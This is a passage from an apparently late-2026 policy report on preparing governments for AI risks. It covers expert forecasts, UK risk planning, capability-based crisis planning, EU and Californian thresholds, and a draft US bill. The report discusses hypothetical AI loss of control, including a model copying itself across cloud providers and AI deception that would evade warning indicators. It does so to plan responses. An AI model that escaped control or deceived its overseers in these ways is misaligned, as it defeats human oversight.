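The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters known for the scenario *AI 2027*, gives a much earlier date. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, dated 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows progress. They mean a system so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.

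FRI's experts were forecasting a harder milestone, because their definition of AGI also requires it to outperform lawyers, accountants and everyone else who works mainly with information. But few people who expected superhuman AI researchers in 2027 would expect the rest to take another 23 years. Some of the gap is due to timing. FRI's experts answered in the spring, while Lifland and colleagues were reacting to METR's autumn estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past. METR gave a range of 1.3 to 3 times and guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the acceleration.

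The AI Futures Project's forecasts have changed a lot. In December 2025 its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's earlier model had. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that by spring Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his date for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August he gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029, and was more bullish than his co-authors. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) also admitted to "huge weaknesses" in the group's original method, including that nobody knows which METR time horizon would correspond to automated coding. Forecasters should revise their estimates when the evidence changes, but a government can't redesign a hiring programme every quarter to match them.

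The new date has critics. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares such forecasts with data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. He finds that the models handle far shorter tasks in real research than the forecasts imply, and that the gap is growing. Benchmarks favour tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, but much real work is messier. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under half. He thinks plans should work whether or not the forecast is right.

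Outsiders cannot settle the argument, partly because Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of what might slow the acceleration, as Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes. Governments could ask to see the analysis in confidence. Few other documents would help them as much in deciding whether to plan for 2027 or 2050.

### What a summary can hide

A summary can make experts seem more united than they are. Murphy and colleagues found that about half the variation in their panel's forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and half from disagreement between experts. If every expert is unsure, asking more of them won't help, and the government needs policies that still work if the forecast is wrong. If the experts contradict each other, some must be closer to the truth, and scoring their forecasts against outcomes may eventually show which. For example, a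 quarter of the superforecasters expected scores of at least 60% on the hard coding problems by 2030, while the median expert expected 33%.

The International AI Safety Report, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, often states that experts disagree, but rarely how many hold each view. It could include dissenting notes, as courts publish minority opinions, to show ministers which findings might be revised or dropped in the next edition.

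Forecasts, by contrast, can look more exact than the questions behind them. In one early survey, FRI described three speeds of AI progress and asked what percentage of its panel would say, in 2030, that each had come true. An Effective Altruism Forum post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), argued that even the slowest of the three came close to AGI by 2030, so respondents who expected slower progress had no suitable answer. Critics also objected that a forecast of how a panel will vote is not the probability that the event will happen. FRI revised its report, according to comments under *Introducing LEAP*. The revision is mildly reassuring about FRI, but a minister who had seen only the first version would not have known about these problems.

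There is also little evidence that governments act on these documents. The clearest documented use of Bengio's review is in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which draws on it to propose what researchers should study. Bengio was on the steering committee for the Consensus as well. The Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report said that the review's findings would inform discussions at India's AI summit in February, and Australia's industry department summarises them on its website. None of these examples shows that a government changed a policy because of the review.

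AISI's November letter to Britain's prime minister had more visible influence than the review, probably in part because it had a single recipient. The review is addressed to governments in general, so no particular minister has to answer it.

Laws seldom specify what information should prompt a government to change its AI rules. Kolt and colleagues examined four AI governance frameworks that allow for later changes, including the EU's AI Act, and found that none does. They don't think this is necessarily a defect, because nobody can list every contingency in advance. But a government could leave its rules open and still commit to responding to new evidence. It could name a minister who must respond within, say, 60 days of each new edition of an evidence review or qualified alert, and explain what will change or why nothing will.

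## Planning for AI crises without predicting them

A minister may learn from an evidence review that an AI system could escape human control, and from a survey how likely experts think that is. If it happened, she would also need to know which official should call the company whose computers were running the system, and whether the company would have to obey. Governments usually choose what to prepare for by ranking dangers by likelihood and impact. They could instead imagine many different crises, work out what they would need to be able to do in each, and prepare first for the tasks that come up most often or matter most.

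### How Britain prepared for the wrong pandemic

The British government ranks national risks in a classified National Security Risk Assessment. The *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) is the public version. For each risk, the responsible department describes a "reasonable worst-case scenario" and estimates how likely it is and how much harm it would do.

This method needs at least a rough probability. Suppose a flood that would kill 1,000 people has a one-in-20 chance of happening in any year, an average of 50 deaths a year. Suppose also that an AI disaster would kill ten million people, and that experts put its yearly chance anywhere between one in a million and one in 10,000. Its average is then between 10 and 1,000 deaths a year, which is anywhere from a fifth of the flood's to twenty times as many, so officials can't say which should rank higher.

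Governments can rank a risk correctly and still make the wrong preparations for it. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins et al., 2026) reports that an influenza pandemic topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020. Officials were right to worry about a pandemic, but they planned around influenza and did not anticipate a disease that, like COVID-19, could be spread by people without symptoms. If they had asked what they would need to do in many kinds of outbreak, they might have prepared to test large numbers of people who felt well.

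The government has since widened its planning to cover all five routes by which a disease can spread, according to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026). This is an improvement, but influenza and COVID-19 both spread mainly through the air, so a planner who varied only the route of transmission could still have missed the spread of COVID-19 by people without symptoms.

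Mengesha and colleagues argue that the British system leaves out the AI dangers that are hardest to foresee. They say it covers only the next two years, excludes emerging risks with an assessed likelihood below one in 100,000 years, and treats AI as a slow pressure on society instead of a possible cause of a sudden emergency. The first criticism is slightly too strong, because the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* uses a two-year horizon for malicious risks, such as terrorism, but a five-year horizon for accidents and natural hazards. The five-year horizon would presumably apply to a model that escaped control by accident.

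The other two criticisms are harder to answer. Defence Online (2026) reports that the government added seven risks to the register in July, as AI was making cyberattacks more sophisticated and more common. The Cabinet Office's list of additions includes cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, but nothing involving an AI system acting outside human control. The government is reviewing its method and, from 2027, may consider several scenarios for each risk.

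### Testing a plan against many futures

Robust decision making starts from a plan instead of a forecast. Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, developed the method in the early 2000s. Analysts test a plan in many possible futures without deciding which is most likely. They identify the conditions shared by the futures in which the plan fails, change the plan to deal with those conditions, and test it again.

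The worked example from the first section illustrates one round of this. The table shows the cost of each plan in six futures, ignoring false alarms. The last column adds a signpost, a condition agreed in advance that prompts a government to change course. Here the government adopts the strict rule if the chance of danger rises above 35%.

| Chance that the danger is real | Detection rate | Strict rule now | Wait with capacity | Wait with capacity and a signpost |
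|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 30 | 6 | 6 |
| 5% | 50% | 30 | 8.25 | 8.25 |
| 20% | 80% | 30 | 18 | 18 |
| 20% | 50% | 30 | 27 | 27 |
| 40% | 80% | 30 | 34 | 32 |
| 40% | 50% | 30 | 52 | 32 |

Waiting fails in the two futures where the danger is likely, and in the worse one it costs 22 more than a strict rule. In other futures, the strict rule costs up to 24 more than waiting. Waiting with the signpost never costs more than 2 extra, which is the cost of the capacity. A government could therefore prefer waiting with the signpost without knowing which of the six futures it was in.

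The table overstates the signpost's value because it assumes that officials know the chance of danger. In practice, they need something they can observe. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes seven indicators, including scheming, manipulation and deception by AI systems. These are reasonable concerns, but a model that successfully deceived its developers would not set off the warning. Officials can much more easily measure the length of the hacking tasks a model can complete, though this is weaker evidence about loss of control.

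Dutch flood planners use a related method, adaptive pathways, which arranges several measures in sequence. They estimate the conditions under which each measure would no longer be enough, and check which other measures would still be available then. A coastal town might raise its dykes now and keep land free for a storm barrier, in case the sea rises faster than expected. The signpost for starting the barrier has to come early enough for the town to finish it before the dykes are no longer enough.

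For AI, the signpost may have to come absurdly early. If a measure takes L months to put in place and the length of task that models can complete doubles every m months, the government must start when that length reaches

signpost = limit × 2^(−L/m)

The programme described earlier needs 30 months to strengthen hospital computers and should finish before AI can do hacking tasks that take an expert eight hours. If the length of tasks AI can do doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February 2026, work has to begin when models can do tasks of about six minutes, a point they had already passed by September 2025. If the government had prepared enough in advance to finish in six months, it could have waited until models could do tasks of more than three hours. Shorter lead times therefore let a government put off expensive decisions until it knows more.

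### From scenarios to a list of tasks

Mengesha and four colleagues, in a research programme run by Arcadia Impact, tried to work out which tasks an AI crisis would require. They considered four kinds of crisis: loss of control, a dangerous concentration of power, AI-assisted biological attacks and AI-assisted cyberattacks.

The paper uses three yes-or-no questions for each kind of crisis to find a scenario for every combination of answers. For loss of control, the questions were whether a few organisations or many had access to the AI, whether the harm was tangible, and whether AI had begun to improve itself repeatedly. Three questions give eight combinations, so four kinds of crisis would make 32 scenarios, although the paper mentions 28 in one place and 29 in another.

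They then listed 65 response capabilities, each pairing a function with a target. For example, "contain" applied to "compute" means that a government can cut off the computers running a model. For each scenario, a rater judges a capability on five criteria.

| Criterion | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Applicable | Does the scenario create a need for it? | Yes or no |
| Deployable | Could a competent government improvise it in time? | Yes or no |
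| Necessary | Would the response fail without it? | Yes or no |
| Effectiveness | How much would it improve the outcome? | 1 to 3 |
| Externalities | How much harm would its use cause? | 1 to 3 |

The first three are called gates, and the last two are called scales. The scales are coarse because a small group of raters can put capabilities in a rough order more reliably than they can give precise scores.

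Suppose an unreleased model copies itself to rented cloud computers on Monday. Its developer notices and tells the government on Tuesday, and by Friday the model has spread to providers in several other countries. The rater looks for the earliest moment when the capability is needed, a government acting in good faith would know this and agree to act, and the action would reach its target. That moment is Tuesday, because the government knows nothing on Monday.

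The rater then imagines that the government orders the cloud provider to shut down the computers on Tuesday. This could end the crisis, so effectiveness is 3. Nothing else would do the same job, so the capability is necessary. Other customers would lose some work, so externalities are 2. The capability is deployable if officials could use it by Thursday, the last moment before the situation gets worse. Officials without the right contacts or a clear legal power would probably not manage a shutdown by then, so the capability fails this gate and the government would have to prepare it in advance.

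The next step is to apply a decision rule. Under the "no-regret" rule, a capability counts in a scenario if it is applicable, its effectiveness is at least 2 and its externalities are at most 2. Under the "worst-case" rule, it counts if it is necessary, its effectiveness is at least 2 and the scenario threatens human existence (severity 3 on another three-point scale). The ratings below are invented.

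| Scenario | Applicable | Necessary | Effectiveness | Externalities | Severity | No-regret | Worst-case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model copies itself to one provider's computers | Yes | Yes | 3 | 2 | 3 | Counts | Counts |
| A self-improving model runs on computers that hospitals in many countries also use | Yes | Yes | 2 | 3 | 3 | Does not count | Counts |
| Criminals rent computers to run a hacking model | Yes | No | 2 | 2 | 1 | Counts | Does not count |
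| Someone makes a pathogen using advice that a model gave weeks ago | No | – | – | – | 2 | Does not count | Does not count |

Containing compute scores 0.5 under both rules, with two scenarios out of four counting in its favour, but the two scenarios are not the same under each rule. The no-regret rule rejects the second scenario because a shutdown would do severe harm in hospitals, which the worst-case rule does not take into account. The method's main practical advantage is that a government can switch between these rules without asking anyone to rate the capabilities again.

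### What the pilot found

Mengesha and colleagues rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice. Two forms of coordination, mobilising the relevant institutions and acting jointly with other countries, ranked highest under all but one counting rule. That rule included only capabilities able to change the course of a crisis. Under it, containing a model's deployment ranked first, at 32% of scenarios, while mobilising institutions counted in 4%.

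The paper also found that governments could improvise part of a response to biological and cyber crises from existing institutions, but much less of a response to a loss of control or a seizure of power. Some loss-of-control scenarios needed 12 of the 13 capabilities, and the paper concludes that one missing capability could make the whole response fail. If each of the 12 worked 90% of the time, independently of the others, the response would succeed only 28% of the time (0.9¹²).

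The method can produce a ranking, but these results are very weak evidence about which capabilities governments need. The researchers who collected the scenarios also rated the capabilities, and they describe the results as illustrative. Including the other 52 capabilities could change the order. A full assessment would cover 65 × 28 = 1,820 capability-scenario pairs, with several raters for each. The team tried using language models as raters to save time, but says that someone must check such ratings against experts' judgements before relying on them.

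Coordination may also have come first partly because of how the team defined it. Almost every crisis requires institutions to mobilise, but cutting off a computer helps only when a computer is causing the harm. The agreement between rules is weaker evidence than it looks, because all of them require a capability to be at least partly effective. Still, naming a lead agency for each kind of crisis takes few resources and would be sensible even without the pilot.

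The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, has applied a looser test to general policy. In CFG's *AI Preparedness*, evaluators scored more than 40 proposals for Europe on urgency, political feasibility, difficulty and performance across five AI futures, which ranged from a plateau to AI that automates its own development. Each evaluator also voted for a top ten. The twenty selected proposals include hiring AI experts into government at close to industry pay, using AI to defend critical infrastructure, and unifying the EU's capital markets.

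Hiring experts looks useful in all five futures. But CFG warns against picking items from the list, because the measures depend on each other and carrying out only some of them may not deliver even some of the benefits. That makes the package less robust than its parts, since a government that lost an election or a budget vote halfway through could have achieved little.

### What the British government has, and what it lacks

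The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) already gives officials several AI futures to plan for. Its method resembles the one in the pilot. More than 70 experts contributed to the original 2023 version. The office defined two extreme outcomes for each of five uncertainties, giving 32 combinations. It removed the implausible ones, and experts voted for five of the remaining 13. The June 2026 update, which AISI helped to produce, uses six uncertainties and keeps five scenarios.

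In the mildest scenario, Slow Burn, progress slows and security measures contain most harms. In Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at almost all cognitive work and poorly controlled systems pose severe risks. The office gives no probabilities and assumes that the UK government does nothing new, so that departments can test their own policies against each scenario. It leaves them to work out what each one would mean for their area and which powers, staff or equipment they would need.

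The National Capabilities Assessment deals with that second question for emergencies in general. In 2026 officials examined 23 response capabilities, and for the first time a dedicated team challenged the findings. The assessment is internal, so outsiders cannot see which capabilities were weak. It tests capabilities against planning assumptions based on reasonable worst cases. If those assumptions include no AI emergency, the assessment covers one only where it resembles an emergency they do include, such as a large cyberattack.

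The Government Office for Science's scenarios would be fairly easy to combine with the capabilities assessment. The office supported the assessment, and Mengesha and colleagues found that each of their own scenarios fitted at least two of the office's five. Few fitted the office's Slow Burn scenario, however, so a government that expected slow progress would have less use for the resulting list.

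They could find no public body responsible for working out which capabilities an AI crisis would require across departments. Britain normally assigns each risk to a lead department, but an escaped model could involve the technology, defence, energy and interior ministries at once. The confusion may go beyond AI, since a UK Parliament committee found "a distinct lack of clarity" about which departments were responsible for which parts of national security. Since the COVID-19 inquiry, the UK Government has prepared internal plans that divide the work between the Cabinet Office and the lead department for each catastrophic risk. The cabinet committee on AI that Burnham announced in November could commission such a plan for loss of control.

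### Plans for losing control of an AI system

Researchers have already written parts of a plan for AI crises. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes three emergencies the US government could face: a model escapes control, a foreign actor steals model weights, or users get past a model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. For each, the paper examines how officials would detect the threat, how they could respond and what was missing.

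In their loss-of-control story, an AI company's models speed up its research two- to threefold, and the next generation speeds it up tenfold. Some employees are alarmed but don't know whom in government to contact. The researchers derived ten recommendations from gaps like this one. These include a hotline staffed by people who understand AI emergencies, regular interviews with company employees, inspectors inside the companies, and plans with triggers for activating them.

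The first part of the story no longer seems far-fetched after METR's autumn estimate of Anthropic's progress. The rest may not follow, but such an acceleration is the kind of signpost that should prompt a government to check whether the hotline exists.

RAND published an outline for loss-of-control response planning in October 2025. Another RAND report, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), recommends protecting model weights and improving companies' safety culture. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates cases where regaining control would be extremely costly from cases where it would be impossible. Because no emergency response can restore control in the second group, an emergency plan would need to include more than ways to shut a model down. Governments would also have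 to invest beforehand in limiting what an AI system could attack.

### Networks and rehearsals

People carrying out these plans would need to know each other. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) compares three past crises to see what existed beforehand and what people improvised. In the 2007–08 financial crisis, central banks and finance ministries could act quickly because they already had staff, powers and ways to reach one another. Governments then strengthened bodies such as the G20 and turned an existing forum into the Financial Stability Board.

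Britain was less ready for the WannaCry attack of May 2017. The malicious software locked more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and cost the National Health Service £92 million. Microsoft had issued a fix two months earlier, but many organisations had not installed it. Some hospital trusts shut down their own systems because they had not received central advice early enough. The recently founded National Cyber Security Centre coordinated the response, partly through informal contacts with companies. An independent researcher stopped the spread by buying a domain name.

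Although the World Health Organization declared an emergency in January 2020, countries mostly improvised their responses to COVID-19 separately. Mengesha and colleagues cite COVID-19, WannaCry and the financial crisis as evidence that governments build response networks during crises instead of before them. That is roughly true of WannaCry, but Chatham House found that existing institutions handled most of the response to the financial crisis. Chatham House concludes that crises speed up the use of such arrangements but rarely create them. It suggests that governments agree on international protocols now, and that the Financial Stability Board's crisis arrangements could be extended to financial shocks caused by AI.

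Exercises can show whether a network works before anyone depends on it. In Britain's Exercise PEGASUS, national departments, devolved governments and local emergency planners tested the response to a pandemic over three main days. The exercise also tested a tool for estimating how many vulnerable people an emergency would affect. The first findings informed a new pandemic strategy in March 2026, and the government plans to publish a full report this winter.

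Exercises on AI have had less visible results. In 2024 the US cybersecurity agency CISA ran two exercises with AI companies on security incidents, and it drew on them for a guide to voluntary information sharing, published in January 2025. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) reports on four runs of Robot Insurgency, a scenario in which participants played the president's senior national security advisers. RAND designed the exercises to explore how the United States should respond to advanced AI. Such a game can reveal that advisers would disagree about whether to shut down a data centre. Governments also need drills with the people who would carry out the order, because the game can't test whether officials could reach the data centre's real operator.

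### Bias, decay and abuse

Planners who refuse to estimate probabilities can still favour some dangers without noticing. In the 2000s, the US government used 15 scenarios to decide which capabilities it needed. Twelve involved terrorism, and the resulting list of capabilities leaned towards terrorism too. Mengesha's team tried to avoid this by stating its yes-or-no questions in advance. But because of one of those questions, about half the loss-of-control scenarios involve AI that improves itself, though a reader may think this has only a 5% chance of happening. The team also chose the more severe scenarios when several fitted the same combination of answers.

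The researchers acknowledge that their choice of scenarios implicitly weights their ranking of capabilities, but their questions are public, so a critic can replace one and see whether the ranking changes. A government could have two teams draw up scenarios separately and prioritise the capabilities that rank high under both sets.

Plans also go out of date. The American scenarios were still shaping the list of capabilities long after the threats had changed. Britain's first AI scenarios, written in 2023, reached the public only in April 2025, and the government replaced them 14 months later. *Planning for Significant Cyber Incidents* (Kotila, Hodgson and colleagues, 2022) recommends testing an approved plan, training staff with it and updating it after each review. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) proposes reviewing AI controls every three or six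 months. Nobody has tested this framework, but given the pace of progress AISI has measured, two reviews a year seem a reasonable minimum. Governments could also require an extra review whenever they pass a signpost.

The risk of abuse is harder to reduce through planning. A government that can cut off a dangerous model within hours can also cut off a model that its opponents use. Chatham House observes that authority tends to concentrate in a few people during a crisis, which lets officials bypass the usual checks. Under one of the pilot's decision rules, a capability qualifies only if using it takes state money and effort without harming others. But the externalities score measures the harm from using a capability as intended, and raters assume throughout that the government is acting in good faith.

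That assumption is odd because one of the study's four crises is a dangerous concentration of power. Raters could score each capability a second time, assuming that the people in charge were trying to stay in power illegally. Mobilising health and cyber agencies would probably still look fairly safe, while containing deployment would look much worse. Legislators could then focus safeguards on the few powers whose scores changed most.

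## Rules built to be revised and powers held in reserve

To shut down a dangerous AI model within days, a government needs a law that already allows it. Legislators have to write that law before they know which models will be dangerous. A precise definition may describe the wrong danger, while a vague one could let officials use the power against almost any AI company. Legislators can reduce this problem by writing rules that can change without another vote and by limiting how long officials can use an emergency power.

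### Five ways to let a law change

| Method | Example | Cost in certainty | Cost in democratic control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated definition | The European Commission can change the amount of computation that brings a model under the strictest rules | A company may start training a model outside the rules and finish it inside them | Officials decide whom the law covers |
| Periodic review | California officials must recommend updated definitions every year | Small, because a review changes nothing by itself | Small, but legislators can ignore the review |
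| Expiry date | A draft US bill would have blocked some state AI laws for three years | Nobody knows which rules will follow | Forces a new vote, but a minority that can block the vote can end the rule |
| If-then rule | A developer must add safeguards if its model can help a novice make a biological weapon | Companies know the rule but not when it will apply | Whoever runs the test decides when the rule applies |
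| Duty that fixes a goal | A developer must reduce serious risks but may choose how | A company can't be sure that it has done enough | Companies, auditors and eventually courts decide what the duty means |

Winter and Bullock call the last method management-based regulation. It stays useful as technology changes, because a company can switch to a better safeguard without a change in the law. But it is harder to enforce than a fixed rule. An official can check on a company's website whether it has published a safety report, but to judge whether the company has reduced a risk enough, she has to understand the model nearly as well as its engineers do. If a legislature writes flexible rules but funds only a small agency to enforce them, it is in effect letting companies decide what the rules mean.

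Legislators who delegate a definition to an agency can keep some control by limiting how far the agency can change it. For example, they could let the agency raise or lower a threshold by up to a factor of ten and require a legislative vote for any larger change.

### The EU's threshold and who can move it

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it, a tenth of the threshold in California and New York. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, based on criteria such as its test results and number of users.

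Computation is a convenient measure because a company can estimate it before training begins, when nobody can test the model. But as developers use more computation every year, a fixed threshold catches models that are no longer among the most capable, which is a reason to raise it. There is also a reason to lower it, because algorithms improve and a model below the threshold can then do what once required a model above it. If algorithms become three times more efficient each year, a developer can match a model trained with 10²⁵ operations two years later using about a ninth of the computation.

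The Commission can raise or lower the threshold through a delegated act, which is a regulation that changes specified parts of a law. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, each have three months to object and can extend that by another three. Either can also revoke this power. Elected politicians therefore keep a veto but don't have to vote for each change.

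Other parts of the Act can change only if the Commission proposes an amendment and both institutions agree. Winter and Bullock point to one such part, the decision to regulate models instead of the companies that make them. It is often unclear whether a modified model counts as a new one with its own full set of duties. The Commission's 2025 guidelines settle part of this question by saying that a company that modifies another company's model generally becomes responsible for a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Officials can revise the guidelines quickly, but courts don't have to follow them.

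A law that applies to companies rather than individual models would avoid the problem of counting models, and it could cover dangers from how a company runs many models together. But it would miss a small company that trains one dangerous model. California and New York combine a revenue test with a computation test.

### European powers nobody seems to have used yet

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and to demand access to the model for this purpose, in addition to asking for documents and imposing fines. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the provider to reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw the model from the European market. These are reserve powers, since a provider that behaves well may never face them.

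By early December the Commission did not appear to have announced an evaluation, a restriction or a fine under these powers. This is weak evidence that officials have been idle, because four months is a short time for such a procedure and an exchange of documents could remain confidential. Companies also have until August 2027 to comply with the Act for models that were already on the market before August 2025.

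Europe has fairly good tools for dealing with a dangerous AI product, because the Commission can keep a model off the European market. It has poor tools for dealing with a dangerous experiment elsewhere, since a market ban would do little about a model that an American company uses only in its own offices.

### Was the Omnibus an adjustment or a retreat?

The Omnibus is the first large revision of the AI Act, so it shows how the EU amends the law when a delegated act is not enough. The Commission proposed it in November 2025, and it became law in July 2026, shortly before the rules for most high-risk systems were due to apply. The Omnibus delayed those rules by 16 months, to December 2027, for software such as hiring systems, and by a year, to August 2028, for AI built into products such as medical devices.

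One can read this as an adjustment to evidence. Companies were supposed to show compliance by following technical standards that the European standards bodies had not finished writing. A hospital supplier, for example, would have had to redesign its software without knowing what an inspector would accept. The Commission originally proposed an if-then rule, under which the duties would have started six or twelve months after it confirmed that the standards and other guidance were ready, and no later than the dates in 2027 and 2028. The duties on providers of the most capable models, where standards mattered less, stayed in force.

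One can also read the delay as a retreat, because European companies and the US government had been pressing the EU to loosen its digital rules. Winter and Bullock quote Mario Draghi's review of European competitiveness, which urged the EU to "profoundly refocus its collective efforts on closing the innovation gap". Late standards are not evidence that hiring software has become less likely to discriminate, and the people it wrongly rejects will wait longer for protection. Parliament and the Council also replaced the if-then rule with fixed dates, so the duties will not start early even if the standards are ready before then.

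The fixed dates are ambiguous evidence, because they also prevent the Commission from stretching the delay. The first reading explains more, but the evidence in question was about the EU's own preparations, not about AI. The EU had passed a rule before building what companies and inspectors needed to apply it. A better test will come in 2027, because if the standards are finished and the EU still delays the rules again, it will be hard to call that learning.

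The Omnibus took about eight months even with a deadline approaching. The Commission could probably have changed the 10²⁵ threshold faster by delegated act, and this speed is the main practical argument for delegating definitions.

### A hundred-million-dollar line

California's legislature passed an earlier AI safety bill, SB 1047, in the summer of 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. It covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Winter and Bullock write that this threshold would have been more or less obsolete within months, because in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading reasoning model, R1. DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of R1's base model.

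That figure is much smaller than what the model cost to develop. DeepSeek calculated it by multiplying about 2.8 million hours of chip use by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. It excludes earlier research and experiments, staff, and the price of the chips, so it is wrong to cite it as the full cost of competing with American companies. But SB 1047 also counted only the computing used in training, at the market price of renting it, so comparing the figure with the bill's threshold is reasonably fair. DeepSeek's base model would have fallen below that threshold by a factor of about 18.

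The $100 million threshold would not have become obsolete, because the most capable American models would have stayed above it, and the bill's drafters mainly wanted to cover the developers of those models. But it would have missed a cheaper model that was nearly as capable, which matters if the danger depends on what a model can do. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the bill's other threshold, 10²⁶ operations, but the $100 million test was part of the statute, so the cheaper model would still have been exempt. According to Winter and Bullock, legislators probably added the cost test to reassure start-ups.

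The EU threshold would not have automatically covered DeepSeek's base model either. Training the model took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold, as estimated from its published size and training data. But the Commission could have designated it individually. That power protects the EU against a badly placed threshold better than choosing the number more carefully would.

California's later law, SB 53, takes a cautious middle course. The state's Department of Technology must review the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer every year, beginning by 1 January 2027, and recommend changes to the Legislature. This keeps the decision with elected politicians and gives companies plenty of warning. But it would not have helped much with DeepSeek, because the Legislature would still have had to pass a new bill.

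### If-then rules and the trouble with the "if"

An if-then rule lets a government agree on a strict measure now and impose it only if a specified condition is met. People who doubt that AI will become dangerous can accept the rule because they expect it never to apply. Most existing examples are company policies. Bengio and colleagues describe a typical one, in which a developer promises stronger security, real-time monitoring and limits on deployment if a model can meaningfully help novices make and use weapons of mass destruction.

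These policies grew out of the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, where 27 countries and the EU signed a statement and 16 developers signed commitments (*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, 2026). The developers promised to publish thresholds for intolerable risk. Governments hoped for shared thresholds, but in January 2026 *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) still found no authoritative set that everyone accepted.

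*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) explains why a threshold is hard to write by comparing how three companies define a dangerous ability to attack computers. OpenAI's "High" threshold depends on what the model can do, such as automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Google DeepMind's depends on the result: whether the model helps attackers enough to add expected harm "at severe scale". The same model could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's. Anthropic once said it had not worked out the right cyber threshold, and in February 2026 it dropped the category from its policy, though it still runs the tests. Companies also often use private tests, so outsiders can't check whether a model has crossed a threshold.

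The paper proposes translating such thresholds into expected harm per year. For each type of attack,

expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

Suppose, with invented numbers, that criminals try an attack 1,000 times a year, 1% of attempts succeed and each success does $10 million of damage. The expected harm is $100 million a year. If a model doubles both the number of attempts and the success rate, the harm rises by $300 million to $400 million. The added harm also depends on how the company releases the model, so a threshold for harm has to specify a release plan as well as a model. If limiting access to vetted partners cut the added harm to a fifth, it would be $60 million. Publishing the weights could push it above $300 million, because users could copy the model and remove its safeguards.

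Figures for the harm cybercrime already causes vary widely. One estimate that Anterola and colleagues use puts the worldwide cost at $500 billion a year, with a range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to $16.6 billion. A model that increased cyber harm by 1% would add $5 billion a year using the worldwide estimate, but $166 million using the FBI figure. If a law set its threshold at $1 billion of added harm a year, the choice of baseline would decide whether the law applied to that model. Anterola and colleagues treat the FBI figure as a lower bound, which seems right, but a company's lawyers would have reason to prefer it because it would keep the model below the threshold.

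For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues found too little evidence to set a numerical threshold. For AI that speeds up AI research, they gave up on listing harms and proposed a trigger based on the rate of progress. An assessor would measure the trend and check whether a new model broke it. This is a sensible way to handle a danger that could take many forms, but it depends on having a reliable trend. AISI's estimate of the doubling time for hacking ability fell from 8 months to 4.7 in one winter, so the same model could have broken the trend under the first estimate but only matched it under the second.

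Companies also have a commercial reason not to agree, because a developer that adopts a low threshold has to pay for safeguards before its rivals do. Anterola and colleagues want a common minimum, with one method of measurement, that any company could exceed. A legislature could adopt such a minimum for cyberattacks now and let an agency revise the numbers. For biological weapons, it might do better to require the safeguards whenever a developer can't rule out that its model gives serious help, since an attack could come before anyone settles on a good number.

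### What Congress might pass

Most of the American rules described so far are state laws or decisions that the president can reverse. Several bills in Congress would replace them with federal statutes, though none had become law by early December. The most detailed bill is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte introduced in July. It began as part of the Great American AI Act, a draft that he and the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan published in June.

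The FRONTIER Act uses every method in the table above except an expiry date on the rules themselves. A new under secretary of commerce would write minimum requirements for companies' safety frameworks and review them every year. The largest developers would need "acceptable" protection against catastrophic risk but could choose how to achieve it. Organisations licensed by the government would check that protection, and would lose their licences if advances in technology made their methods obsolete. This is an unusually direct way to keep tests up to date.

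The goal itself is very loose, because protection counts as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. A developer that expects its model to cure several diseases could use this test to justify a large risk to the public.

The bill's delegated definition covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Every two years, the under secretary must consider whether to change that number, taking improvements in algorithms into account. Oddly, she may only raise it, which is a flaw because better algorithms are the main reason to lower such a threshold. The one-way rule assures small companies that the law will not expand to cover them, but Congress would have to vote again if cheap models became dangerous. SB 1047 had the same drawback.

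The strongest reserve power in the bill is an emergency order to stop or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model. It would work like this:

1. The commerce secretary makes a preliminary decision that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk, defined by the same numbers of casualties and amount of damage as in SB 53.
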